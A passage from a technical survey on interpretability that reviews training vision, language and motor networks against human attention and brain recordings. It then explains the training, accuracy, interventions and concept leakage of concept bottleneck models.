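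In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) fine-tuned only the attention weights of a ViT on SALICON maps. The network's attention became more like people's, while its accuracy stayed the same on ordinary, corrupted and unfamiliar photographs. Knights takes this as evidence that attention can be made human-like without reducing accuracy, and that doing so makes the model more interpretable. But we would also expect unchanged accuracy if the new attention pattern had little influence on the answers, and the study did not test whether people understood the network better. The result also does not hold for every architecture, since a similar procedure lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7% and made its maps less human-like.

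The most human-like parts of a language model are not necessarily the ones that produce its answers. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares attention heads, the separate units that compute attention, with brain activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. When the researchers disabled heads, similarity to the brain signal predicted which ones mattered for correct answers much less well than a direct test of each head's effect. The comparison used a single average brain signal and eight kinds of sequence, so other recordings might match different heads.

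A more direct check is to change the input and see whether the output changes. Zhou and colleagues removed the crosshair from the camera image of a robot trained to use it, and success at stacking bowls fell from 72% to 58%. The robot was using the cue but could still complete most attempts without it.

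## Experiments that train models on brain recordings

Similarity judgments and importance maps capture what people say or do when they look at a picture, while brain recordings capture part of the processing that comes before the response. Researchers can also collect brain recordings from animals. Brains cope with noise and small alterations that fool networks, so several groups have used recordings as an extra training signal in the hope of making networks more robust.

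### One loss for the task, one for the brain

The network learns its ordinary task while one of its layers learns to resemble the recordings. Training minimises

*L* = *L*_task + α *L*_neural

where *L*_task is the usual loss, such as classification error, and α sets how much the recordings count. The two terms can use different pictures. At each step, the network classifies a batch of labelled photographs for the first term, then processes some of the pictures that the animal or person saw for the second. Nobody needs the recordings once training ends.

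One way to compute the second term is to compare similarity matrices:

*L*_neural = Σ (*B*ᵢⱼ − *N*ᵢⱼ)²

Here *B*ᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the brain's responses to pictures *i* and *j*, and *N*ᵢⱼ is the same quantity for the layer's activations. If two pictures have a similarity of 0.6 in the brain and 0.2 in the layer, the pair adds 0.16 to the loss.

Another way is to give the network a small branch that predicts the recorded responses. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* that this is a looser constraint, because the branch could compensate if the layer's similarity structure moved away from the brain's. A third method uses canonical correlation analysis to find weighted sums of network units and of neurons that rise and fall together, and rewards high correlations between them.

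The recordings vary in detail. Two-photon imaging, which Li and colleagues used in mice, follows thousands of neurons at once through a microscope. Electrodes implanted in macaques pick up fewer neurons. In people, researchers mostly use fMRI or electroencephalography (EEG). EEG measures voltages on the scalp and shows precisely when they occur, but only roughly where they come from.

Almost any extra loss term can act as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a network from fitting quirks of its training data. A gain over ordinary training therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything from the brain. To check, researchers repeat the training with random numbers, or with recordings shuffled so that the responses no longer match the pictures that caused them. If these help as much as the real recordings, the benefit comes from regularisation or from some general statistical property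 of neural activity.

### Mouse and macaque visual cortex

Li and colleagues showed awake mice 5,100 grayscale photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. A neuron's response to the same picture varies a lot between showings, so similarities between the responses to different pictures, when computed from single showings, correlated at only 0.39 with similarities averaged over repeats. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict each neuron's response from the picture, the mouse's pupils and its running speed. Similarities computed from these predictions correlated with the averages at 0.73, and the researchers used them as the training target.

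They then trained a ResNet-18 to sort grayscale CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes while matching the mouse similarities. Under the heaviest noise it classified about 50% of pictures correctly, compared with about 20% for a network trained on the labels alone, and it lost only a little accuracy on clean pictures. A shuffled similarity matrix and similarities from a layer of VGG both helped less. The raw mouse data, without the predictive model, did not give the same improvement.

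The networks ranked in the same order on adversarial attacks. The table shows the median size of the smallest change that made each network err, so higher is better. One column gives the size as the largest change to any pixel, and the other as the square root of the summed squared changes over all pixels.

| Similarities used in training | Largest pixel change | Combined change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
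| VGG layer | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The shuffled matrix produced about half the gain that the mouse data did, so at most half of the gain from the mouse data reflects something specific to how mice represent those pictures. Both gains are small compared with that of adversarial training, which reached 0.029 on the first measure. Li and colleagues point out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, though their own method roughly doubled training time.

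Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019), in *Improved object recognition using neural networks trained to mimic the brain's statistical properties*, used much less data: 392 V1 neurons in three anaesthetised macaques, and 270 natural images. They trained an early layer of CORnet-Z, a small network whose blocks correspond to successive visual areas, to match the V1 similarity matrices while the network learned to classify CIFAR-100. They applied this matching only during the first 10 of 100 rounds of training. Accuracy on clean test pictures rose modestly but reliably over ten random starting points. The brain-matched networks were also more robust to scrambling 10% to 50% of the training labels. The study did not test adversarial attacks.

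The shuffled control left little evidence that the networks gained information specific to the brain. Federer and colleagues shuffled the pictures separately for each neuron, which preserves each neuron's range of responses but removes the link to what the monkey saw. Networks trained on the shuffled data were almost as accurate as those trained on the real data. For both, 23.9% of errors fell in the right broad group of classes, compared with 22.8% for networks trained without neural data.

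Random targets help to show what the networks learned. In one control, the researchers drew each "neural" response from a bell curve with V1's mean (0.495) and standard deviation (0.582), and this worked fairly well. In another, they raised the mean to 5, and it worked less well. When responses are independent draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cosine similarity of two different pictures should be about

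μ² / (μ² + σ²)

The target similarity between pictures is roughly 0.42 for the first control and 0.99 for the second, so the first trains a network to keep pictures moderately distinct and the second trains it to treat them all as nearly identical. Federer and colleagues also found that activations in the matched layer varied more between pictures after training on V1 data. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a useful amount of variation between pictures, which a researcher could specify without recording any neurons.

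Training later layers to match V1 lowered accuracy, as did training deeper layers to match recordings from two higher areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. Federer and colleagues caution that they may not have found the right settings for the higher areas.

*Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2022) reports more success with the inferior temporal cortex, where responses relate more closely to what an object is. Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained the late layers of CORnet-S, a relative of CORnet-Z, to match macaque recordings. The network then agreed better with recordings from animals and images held out of training, resisted adversarial attacks better and agreed more with human behaviour on several benchmarks. The gain in human agreement matters most here because the recordings came from monkeys and contained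 no human answers. Training for robustness did not have the reverse effect in the adversarially trained networks that Qian and colleagues tested, which were no closer to macaque cortex than ordinary ones.

### Human EEG and several brain areas at once

Implanting electrodes is invasive and costly, so Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, used scalp recordings (EEG) instead. Ten people had viewed 16,540 THINGS images four times each. The researchers took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further to name the object and predict the EEG signal at 17 electrodes and 100 time points. They trained 720 models, one for each combination of 24 designs for the EEG branch, ten people and three random starting points.

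Averaged over the stronger attacks, the best design kept 4 to 8 percentage points more accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-50, depending on the type of attack. A simpler design that used only the network's last block gained 1 to 2 points. Shuffled and random EEG also improved robustness, although real EEG improved it most.

Designs that predicted the EEG better were also more robust, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. The correlation was strongest for signals about 0.09 to 0.14 seconds after the picture appeared. Guo and colleagues suggest that robustness grows as the network captures more of the neural signal's statistics. However, the designs differ in which layers feed the EEG branch, and changing more layers could improve both prediction and robustness without one causing the other.

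A more recent experiment gave less encouraging results for small vision networks. In *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026), the researchers trained CORnet-Z on CIFAR-100 while matching its blocks to macaque recordings from V1, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. The data covered 166 neurons in V1 and 256 recording sites in the other two areas. They compared three ways of matching and tested each network on 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and noise.

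The first training objective is a form of canonical correlation analysis that passes the network's and the brain's responses through small networks before comparing them. The second, InfoNCE, rewards the network when its response to a picture matches the brain's response to that picture better than the brain's responses to other pictures. The third, VICReg, pulls matching responses together while keeping each feature varied and preventing features from duplicating one another.

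With all three brain areas, VICReg improved accuracy on 4 of the 19 corruptions, InfoNCE on 2 and the correlation method on none. Randomising the recordings hurt the correlation method badly, affected VICReg mildly and made no difference to InfoNCE. The correlation method's drop is poor evidence that brain data helps, because the method was no better than ordinary training even with the real recordings. InfoNCE's small benefit evidently came from the loss itself. The best support for a benefit from brain-specific information is therefore VICReg's improvement on four corruptions, but that network classified only about 45% of clean pictures correctly. Each round of training took 77 seconds instead of 14.

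*Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (Kapitonova and Ball, 2026) reviews several other recent vision experiments with larger claims. Shao and colleagues (2025) guided networks with human fMRI and found that the gain in robustness depended on the brain area. Chen and colleagues (2026) aligned a model with the structure of fMRI responses and improved its generalisation to new visual categories. Kapitonova and Ball also describe a dispute over early EEG experiments that showed pictures in blocks. If all the pictures of one class appear together, a network can learn slow drifts in the signal and appear to have learned about the pictures.

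### Language and speech

For language and speech models, researchers usually train a pretrained model further to predict people's brain responses to words or sounds. Some call this brain-tuning. Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) did this with BERT, using fMRI and magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. Kapitonova and Ball say the training preserved BERT's performance on other language tasks, which would mean only that the brain data did no harm. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, instead list it among the studies in which performance on such tasks improved.

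Later reports are more clearly positive. Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained speech models to predict several participants' responses jointly, which improved both the models' predictions of brain activity and their performance on tasks about meaning. Negi and colleagues (2025) used fMRI from bilingual people to improve language models on multilingual tasks. Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) used fMRI to guide a language model's fine-tuning and reported better deductive reasoning on the tasks they tested.

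None of these gains by itself shows that the brain supplied useful information. A model that learns to predict responses to a story also gets extra training on the story, which could improve its grasp of meaning whatever the recordings contain. A good control would keep the same text and shuffle the fMRI signal in long blocks, since shuffling single moments would also destroy the slow rise and fall that makes fMRI predictable. Ying and colleagues note that, in experiments that add a neural term to the loss, shuffled targets have sometimes reproduced much of the reported benefit. A gain on language tasks is evidence of the brain's contribution only to the extent that it exceeds the gain from such a control.

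### Motor control

Kapitonova and Ball extended the recipe from perception to movement, with more controls than the vision studies. They trained two kinds of network to move a simulated arm, with two joints and six muscles, to a target. One was a transformer that issued all its commands in advance. The other was a GRU, a recurrent network that received feedback at every step. The teacher was the activity of the motor cortex in three macaques as they reached for targets in 36 conditions. Training minimised the error at the end of the reach minus a reward for matching:

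*L* = *L*_reach − α ρ(*H*, *Z*)

where *H* holds the network's internal states, *Z* holds the cortical activity at matching moments of matching reaches, and ρ is an average canonical correlation between them. The reward phased in over the first 60 updates.

The controls included training without a teacher and training with shuffled cortical activity, artificial signals or the monkeys' recorded hand movements as the teacher. The shuffled version paired each reach with the complete cortical activity from a different reach. The table gives the median error, in square millimetres, on reaches in eight directions that were absent from both the teacher data and the training. Each figure summarises 100 networks.

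| Network and monkey | No teacher | Shuffled cortex | Hand movement | Cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, monkey 1 | 79.8 | 95.6 | 56.8 | 62.4 |
| GRU, monkey 2 | 58.8 | 50.7 | 38.9 | 29.6 |
| GRU, monkey 3 | 55.2 | 53.6 | 47.2 | 47.8 |
| Transformer, monkey 1 | 91.2 | 125.3 | 65.7 | 66.6 |
| Transformer, monkey 2 | 30.2 | 31.2 | 18.3 | 10.3 |
| Transformer, monkey 3 | 27.2 | 35.2 | 18.1 | 16.3 |

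Training with the cortical teacher gave better results than training without a teacher in every row, by 13% to 66%. Shuffled activity gave worse results than no teacher in four rows, so matching the general statistics of cortex was not enough. This contrasts with the results Federer and colleagues got with shuffled V1 data, but the two controls differ. Federer's shuffle removed most of the structure from the target, whereas this one kept the structure and paired it with the wrong reaches, which could mislead a network.

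The movement teacher is therefore the more demanding comparison, and it had the lowest error in three of the six rows. Across all the tests, including reaches used in training, the cortical teacher had the lowest error 10 times out of 18 and the movement teacher 8 times. In pooled comparisons, the cortical teacher was significantly better on trained and new directions, but not on the eight original conditions withheld from the network's training. Most of its advantage came from one monkey. When the researchers added noise to the GRU's feedback, the two teachers differed significantly only for that monkey.

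How the cortical teacher was built may help explain why the two teachers are so close. Kapitonova and Ball kept only the part of cortical activity that best predicted the hand's position and speed. Much of what the network learned from the brain may therefore have been information about movement that a camera could also supply.

They also looked for low tangling, a property of motor cortex that training had not targeted. Activity is tangled when two nearly identical states change in very different directions, so a little noise can send the system the wrong way. The cortical teacher cut tangling in the GRUs by 48% to 68%, and across all teachers and animals, less tangling went with smaller errors (correlation 0.69). But all the other teachers reduced tangling too, and in monkey 3 the movement teacher reduced it most. This suggests that untangled states help with control, and that training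 on brain recordings is one of several ways to produce them.

### Few recordings, large models

Large models have billions of weights, but the datasets above contain only hundreds or thousands of images. Li and colleagues had to train a second network to clean up the mouse data before the recordings helped much, so their classifier in effect learned from a model of the mouse's neural responses. AligNet similarly used human similarity judgments to correct a strong teacher model, which then labelled millions of triplets. This approach makes scarce data more useful, but the final model also learns the intermediate model's errors, and the recordings or judgments cannot correct errors outside what they cover.

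Ying and colleagues limit how much a large model can change by using low-rank adaptation, which freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable ones. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. They use fMRI recordings of four people watching the television series *Friends*, and their models take in video, sound and text.

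| What the recordings could change | Trainable parameters | Correlation with fMRI, new season | Correlation with fMRI, other films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final layers that predict fMRI | 52.5 million | 0.307 | 0.212 |
| These layers and the adapter | 61.4 million | 0.327 | 0.228 |
| These layers and the whole model below them | 20.3 billion | 0.326 | 0.225 |

Updating all of a model's weights gave no advantage over updating only the adapter. Adapters improved fMRI prediction on all nine models tested, the largest of which had 104 billion parameters. An adapter trained on three people kept 97% of its benefit for a fourth, so recordings from a few people can evidently change a large model in ways that fit other people's brains too. But these scores measure only how well a model predicts fMRI, and better prediction need not make a model more robust or better at reasoning. If recordings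 can adjust only a small part of a large model, most of its internal organisation will still come from its original training data.

The scores also provide little evidence about interpretability, and the work on robustness mostly left it aside. Li and colleagues planned to compare the patterns that most excite units in networks trained with and without mouse data, but their 2019 results cover only noise and attacks. The losses also don't give individual units a clear meaning. Matching similarity matrices leaves the layer's space as free to rotate as training on human judgments did, and Kapitonova and Ball note that their correlation score does too.

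Ying and colleagues come closest to testing whether training on brain recordings makes models interpretable. They describe their adapted models as interpretable because they could work out which type of input drove the prediction for each brain region. Video mattered most for early visual cortex and sound for auditory cortex, as neuroscientists would expect. The adapter also increased the influence of sound and mixed the three types of input more within the model. Their analysis shows which inputs the model uses to predict activity in each region, but not what the model's features represent.

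## How concept bottleneck models work and how accurate they are

A concept bottleneck model gives each concept on a list its own unit, so a person can name what each unit means. Training on similarity judgments, importance maps or brain recordings doesn't give individual units meanings like this.

### From input to concepts to answer

A concept bottleneck model first uses a large network *g* to turn an input *x*, such as a knee X-ray, into a list of concept values, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*). A much smaller function *f* then computes the answer from that list, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). *Concept Bottleneck Models* builds such a model by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and training each unit to predict its concept. Every training example therefore needs a label for each concept as well as the right answer.

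In the 2020 experiments, one model graded the severity of knee arthritis from ten concepts that radiologists had scored, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Another identified 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing color and beak shape. The bird photographs came from CUB, a set of 11,788 images that has become the standard test for these models.

Training uses a task loss, which measures the error in the answer, and a concept loss, which measures the error in the concepts. Independent training fits *g* to the concept labels and, separately, fits *f* to the true concept values. In use, *f* then receives predicted values, with errors it never met in training. Sequential training fits *g* first and then fits *f* to the predictions of *g*, so *f* can learn to rely less on a concept that *g* often gets wrong. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

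*L*_task + λ *L*_concept

Joint training lets errors in the answer change how *g* computes the concepts. As λ, the weight on the concept loss, approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training, and the result is an ordinary network.

The table gives the error of each version on new images. The knee figures are root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 3. The ordinary network has no concept units, so its concept error is measured with linear probes.

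| Training | Error in knee grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it reduced accuracy on the bird task by 2.4 to 6.8 points. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts when they assign the grade, so those concepts probably leave out little of what is needed to predict it.

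The paper also analyses a simple linear case that suggests when a bottleneck should help. Suppose the answer depends on the input only through *k* concepts, and compare the bottleneck with a regression on all *d* dimensions of the input. With plenty of data, the bottleneck's excess error, beyond what noise makes unavoidable, is at most this fraction of the regression's:

((*k*/*d*) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

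Here σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the answers and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and σ_C² a tenth of σ_Y², the fraction is 0.11/1.1, or 0.1. The analysis assumes that the list of concepts is complete, so it does not account for how missing concepts limit accuracy.

A bottleneck can also make a model more robust to changes in the background of an image. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the bottleneck models did so in 48% to 50%. In training, the background predicted a bird's attributes less well than its species, because species on different backgrounds share attributes. The researchers don't expect the same gain from an arbitrary list of concepts.

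### Correcting one concept

Because *f* receives only the list, a person can change one value and recompute the answer. Researchers call this an intervention. Suppose a model grades knees with the formula

grade = 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs

For one X-ray, the network predicts a narrowing score of 1 and a spur score of 2, so the grade is 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.8. A radiologist sees that the apparent spurs are an imaging artifact and sets the spur score to 0. The grade falls to 0.8, and she knows that her correction caused the whole change.

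*Concept Bottleneck Models* simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concept values with those recorded in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were correct, the independently trained model did best, because its *f* had learned from true values. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse after corrections, because its units did not closely match the concepts they were named after.

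Good concept predictions are not enough to make corrections effective. When the researchers replaced their usual small network for *f* with a linear formula, accuracy before correction was similar but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

In the sequential and joint bird models, *f* receives raw scores that can take any value, so someone who knows that the wing is red has no obvious number to enter. The researchers used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Passing *f* probabilities between 0 and 1 instead made corrections to a joint model work better, but raised its error without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%.

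No clinician or birdwatcher took part in these tests, and the simulated corrections in the bird test were always right. An intervention also changes only a number in the model. If arthritis causes swelling, correcting the swelling value may make the model's grade more accurate, even though reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

### Retrofitting a trained network

Few datasets have concept labels, and retraining a good network to add a bottleneck is expensive. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead freeze a trained network and look for the concepts in its representation. For each concept, they take 50 pictures that show it and 50 that don't, and find the linear boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The vector *c* perpendicular to that boundary is the concept's direction. An image with activations *a* gets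 the score

(*a* · *c*) / ‖*c*‖²

and a sparse linear layer, with most of its weights at zero, computes the answer from the scores. The concept pictures can come from another dataset. On CUB, an ordinary bottleneck model needed about 20 times as many annotations to do as well.

If the listed concepts are not enough, the researchers add a side channel. They keep the concept part fixed and fit a second linear function, which takes all of the network's activations as input and adds its output to the result. The table compares the versions. The skin figures are the probability that the model scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

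| Task | Concepts | Original network | Concepts alone | With side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 170 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CUB birds | 112 | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that eight concepts were enough to match the original model on both skin datasets. The concepts alone nearly matched it on HAM10000 but scored 0.085 lower on ISIC.

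On CIFAR-100, a bottleneck with 170 concepts lost 18.1 points of accuracy. A list of 527 concepts, scored with CLIP instead of labelled pictures, recovered 8.0 of those points, and adding a side channel recovered another 9.1. So about half of the lost accuracy came back through information that no listed concept describes.

According to the paper, the side channel changes predictions only where the concept part is wrong, but on CIFAR-100 that is nearly half the pictures. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the drawback as reduced faithfulness to the bottleneck.

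### Letting a language model write the list

To choose the concepts that matter for each class, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They prompted it for the most important features for recognising each class, the things people most often see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then removed phrases that were too long, too similar to a class name or to one another, or absent from the training pictures.

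CLIP supplies the concept labels by scoring how well each training image matches each phrase. A linear layer on top of the frozen network then learns one unit per phrase, so that the unit is most active on the images CLIP scores highest for that phrase. The researchers discard any unit whose activity doesn't closely match CLIP's scores, then fit a sparse final layer that uses 25 to 35 concepts per class.

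This is cheap, since according to *Language in a Bottle* (2022), which uses a similar method, 500 candidate sentences from GPT-3 cost about $0.20 per class, or about $200 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table compares label-free models with the original networks and with the same networks given an equally sparse final layer but no concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts | Original network | Sparse, no concepts | Sparse, with concepts |
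|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| CUB | 211 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

On ImageNet the model lost about 4 points of accuracy, nearly 2 of them because of the sparse final layer. On CIFAR-100 and Places365, the concepts gave higher accuracy than the network's own units when both fed an equally sparse final layer. The ImageNet result was the first at that scale, but it used a ResNet-50, which was already old in 2023, so it is weak evidence of how much a bottleneck would reduce the accuracy of the best current classifiers.

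### How many concepts, and which ones

The CIFAR-100 results of the two methods can be compared because they use the same underlying network. Accuracy was 52.0% with 170 concepts, 60.0% with 527 and 65.1% with 824, against 70.1% for the unrestricted network. The number of concepts doesn't explain the whole rise, since the methods also differ. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) varied the number of concepts within a single method and averaged accuracy over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB. Accuracy was already reasonable with 50 concepts, rose as more were added, and was nearly flat by 300.

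A longer concept list can also weaken the bottleneck. The ResNet-50 layer that feeds the ImageNet model has 2,048 units and the concept layer has 4,505, so a linear map from one to the other can preserve all the original information, whatever the concepts are called. If the final layer could use every concept for every class, it could in principle reproduce the original network exactly. Making the final layer sparse prevents this, and the label-free models become more accurate when it is not sparse.

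Two concept bottleneck models with the same accuracy may differ greatly in how much a person would have to read to follow one decision. *VLG-CBM* (2024) therefore compares models at an equal number of effective concepts, the average number of concepts that the final layer uses per class.

Accuracy depends on which concepts are used as well as how many. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) reverses the usual order by using a sparse autoencoder to find features in CLIP's image representation and then naming each one. The same features were used for four datasets, including ImageNet, and almost always gave better accuracy than concept lists written for the particular task. This suggests that lists written by people or language models leave out features that are useful for classification. The better accuracy does not show that the names given to the features are correct.

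### Widening each concept

A single number can say how likely it is that a bird has white wings, but not what kind of white wings they are. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replace the number with a vector. For every concept *i*, the network computes one vector for the case where the concept is present, *ĉ*ᵢ⁺, and one for the case where it is absent, *ĉ*ᵢ⁻. It also estimates a probability *p̂*ᵢ that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

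*ĉ*ᵢ = *p̂*ᵢ *ĉ*ᵢ⁺ + (1 − *p̂*ᵢ) *ĉ*ᵢ⁻

Suppose the two vectors for "white wings" are (2, 1) and (0, −1), and the model predicts a probability of 0.1. The mixture is then (0.2, −0.8). If a birdwatcher sees white wings and sets the probability to 1, the mixture becomes (2, 1). During training, the researchers made such corrections at random a quarter of the time so that the final layer would learn to respond to them.

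The gains were largest where the concept list was poor. When classifying celebrity photographs into 256 classes with only six concepts, the model was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a network with no concepts. On one artificial task, it was up to 45 points more accurate than bottlenecks that represent each concept with a single number.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared this design with a hybrid that adds unlabelled units to an ordinary bottleneck. The hybrid was also accurate, but correcting its concepts had little effect because the final layer could get much of the information it needed from the unlabelled units. After several corrections, it did worse than a plain bottleneck. *Concept Bottleneck Models* had warned in 2020 that such a side channel may carry information about the concept a person is trying to change.

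The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) says that concept embeddings keep the clear attribution of the bottleneck design, because the final step combines them linearly. This is true only in the sense that one can still calculate how much each concept's vector contributed to the answer. The network computes each vector from the image, so the vector for "white wings" may be (2, 1) for one bird and (1, 3) for another, and its contribution depends on more than whether the wings are white.

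Concept embedding models lost little accuracy after a few wrong corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the wrong vector still carries useful information about the task. This would help a careless user, but it also means that much of the answer doesn't depend on the concept's value.

### Where the accuracy comes from in 2026

In tests on CUB reported in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), a concept embedding model was about as accurate as an unrestricted network, identifying 81.8% of birds correctly compared with 81.7%. Models with a more readable final step did worse. LICEM, which computes each answer as a weighted sum of concept scores with weights chosen for each image, reached 70.4%. DCR, which builds a logical rule for each image, reached 19.8%. CMR, which picks from a stored set of rules, scored about 0.5%, the same as guessing among 200 species, so its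 training probably failed in that setup.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) first trained classifiers using only the concept labels that people had given each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds. Models with reported accuracies over 70% must therefore be using information beyond these labels.

Concept bottleneck models' high accuracy at predicting concepts comes partly from the way researchers prepare the labels. The usual version of the CUB bird dataset gives every bird of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, even if a photograph shows only the head. These labels agree with the annotations for individual photographs in only 82% of cases. A network can predict them almost perfectly by recognising the species and recalling its attributes.

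Saralajew and colleagues then trained models on both kinds of label and checked how many species a linear probe could identify from the concept scores alone. They repeated this after rounding each score to yes or no.

| Concept labels | Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe on concept scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per species | Plain bottleneck | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
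| Per species | Concept embeddings | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Per photograph | Plain bottleneck | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Per photograph | Concept embeddings | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The last row shows most clearly where the accuracy comes from. Yes-or-no concepts gave 38.8%, close to what the human annotations support. The decimals in the scores added 13 points and the vectors behind them another 15, so more than 40% of that model's accuracy came from information beyond the yes-or-no concepts. The plain bottleneck still reached 52.1% when its scores were rounded to yes or no, so even yes-or-no predictions can contain information about species that the human annotations lack.

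The researchers also limited how much of the image each concept unit received. With a ResNet-50, whose units take in most of the image, a probe on the concept scores identified the species with 72% accuracy. With networks that scored each concept from a single patch, species accuracy fell to 43% for patches 33 pixels wide, 32% for 17 pixels and 16% for 9. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 76.2%, so species accuracy dropped partly because the patch networks recognize images less well. Joint training raised the 33-pixel model's species accuracy from 43% to 55%, but cut its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

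The 37.5% is not a hard limit, because a single online worker annotated each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a network can detect subtle differences that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat it as the middle of a range, though they don't say how wide, and they don't consider all of the accuracy above it a defect. They argue that accuracy on CUB can't be credited to the concepts until someone has checked that the concepts produced it.

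### What a user can read and what stays hidden

In a plain bottleneck with a linear final layer, the score for each class is the sum of the concepts' values, each multiplied by its weight. Listing these terms explains the final step exactly, whereas a saliency map only estimates what mattered. When the label-free CUB model recognised a red-headed woodpecker, the largest term was "a red head", and the absence of "a rosy breast" also raised that class's score.

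Oikarinen and colleagues corrected some of their ImageNet model's errors by hand. They looked for errors in which the concept scores seemed right but a weight in the final layer was wrong, and changed ten of the 4.5 million weights. This fixed 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong. They report only edits that turned out well, so the figures don't show how often such an edit would help.

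Other errors could not be fixed this way. Sometimes the list lacked a concept the model needed, as when two species of snake differ in a fine pattern that is hard to put into words. Sometimes a concept score was wrong. The model called one kitchen strainer a poke bonnet because its unit for "a hat" had a value of 2.70. Setting that value to 0 corrected the answer for that picture.

The correction did not explain why the network had detected a hat, and it would not help with the next strainer. The final layer has 34,550 nonzero weights, which a patient person could in principle read. The network that computes the concepts has more than 23 million weights, and Oikarinen and colleagues describe it as mostly a black box.

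## Whether the concepts in a bottleneck mean what their names say

The "a hat" unit's response to a kitchen strainer was an obvious error. A unit can also detect its concept correctly in every picture and still pass other information to the final layer. Since 2021, researchers have audited bottleneck models for this problem, called concept leakage.

### A correct concept that carries a hidden factor

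Take again the label that is 1 only when two coins both show 1, and a model with a unit for the first coin only. Suppose training produces these values:

| Named coin | Unnamed coin | Unit's value | Rounded value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who checks the rounded values will find the unit right every time. But a final layer that answers 1 whenever the value exceeds 0.75 is also right every time, although the named coin alone supports only 75% accuracy. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

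*I*(*Y*; *Ĉ* | *C*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *H*(*Y* | *Ĉ*, *C*)

where *C* is the yes-or-no value, *Ĉ* the decimal one and *H* the uncertainty that remains about the label. Here the yes-or-no value leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty and the decimal value leaves none, so the leak is 0.5 bits.

Joint training favors this arrangement. When the named coin shows 1, a model without leakage can only give the label even odds, for a task loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Using 0.9 and 0.6 instead of 1 removes that loss but adds an average of 0.31 to the concept loss, so leaking lowers the total loss whenever λ, the weight on the concept loss, is below about 2.2. Values of 0.99 and 0.97 carry the same information but add an average of only 0.02, so they lower the total for any λ up to about 34. A larger λ mostly narrows the gap between the values, and a final layer with large enough weights can still distinguish them.

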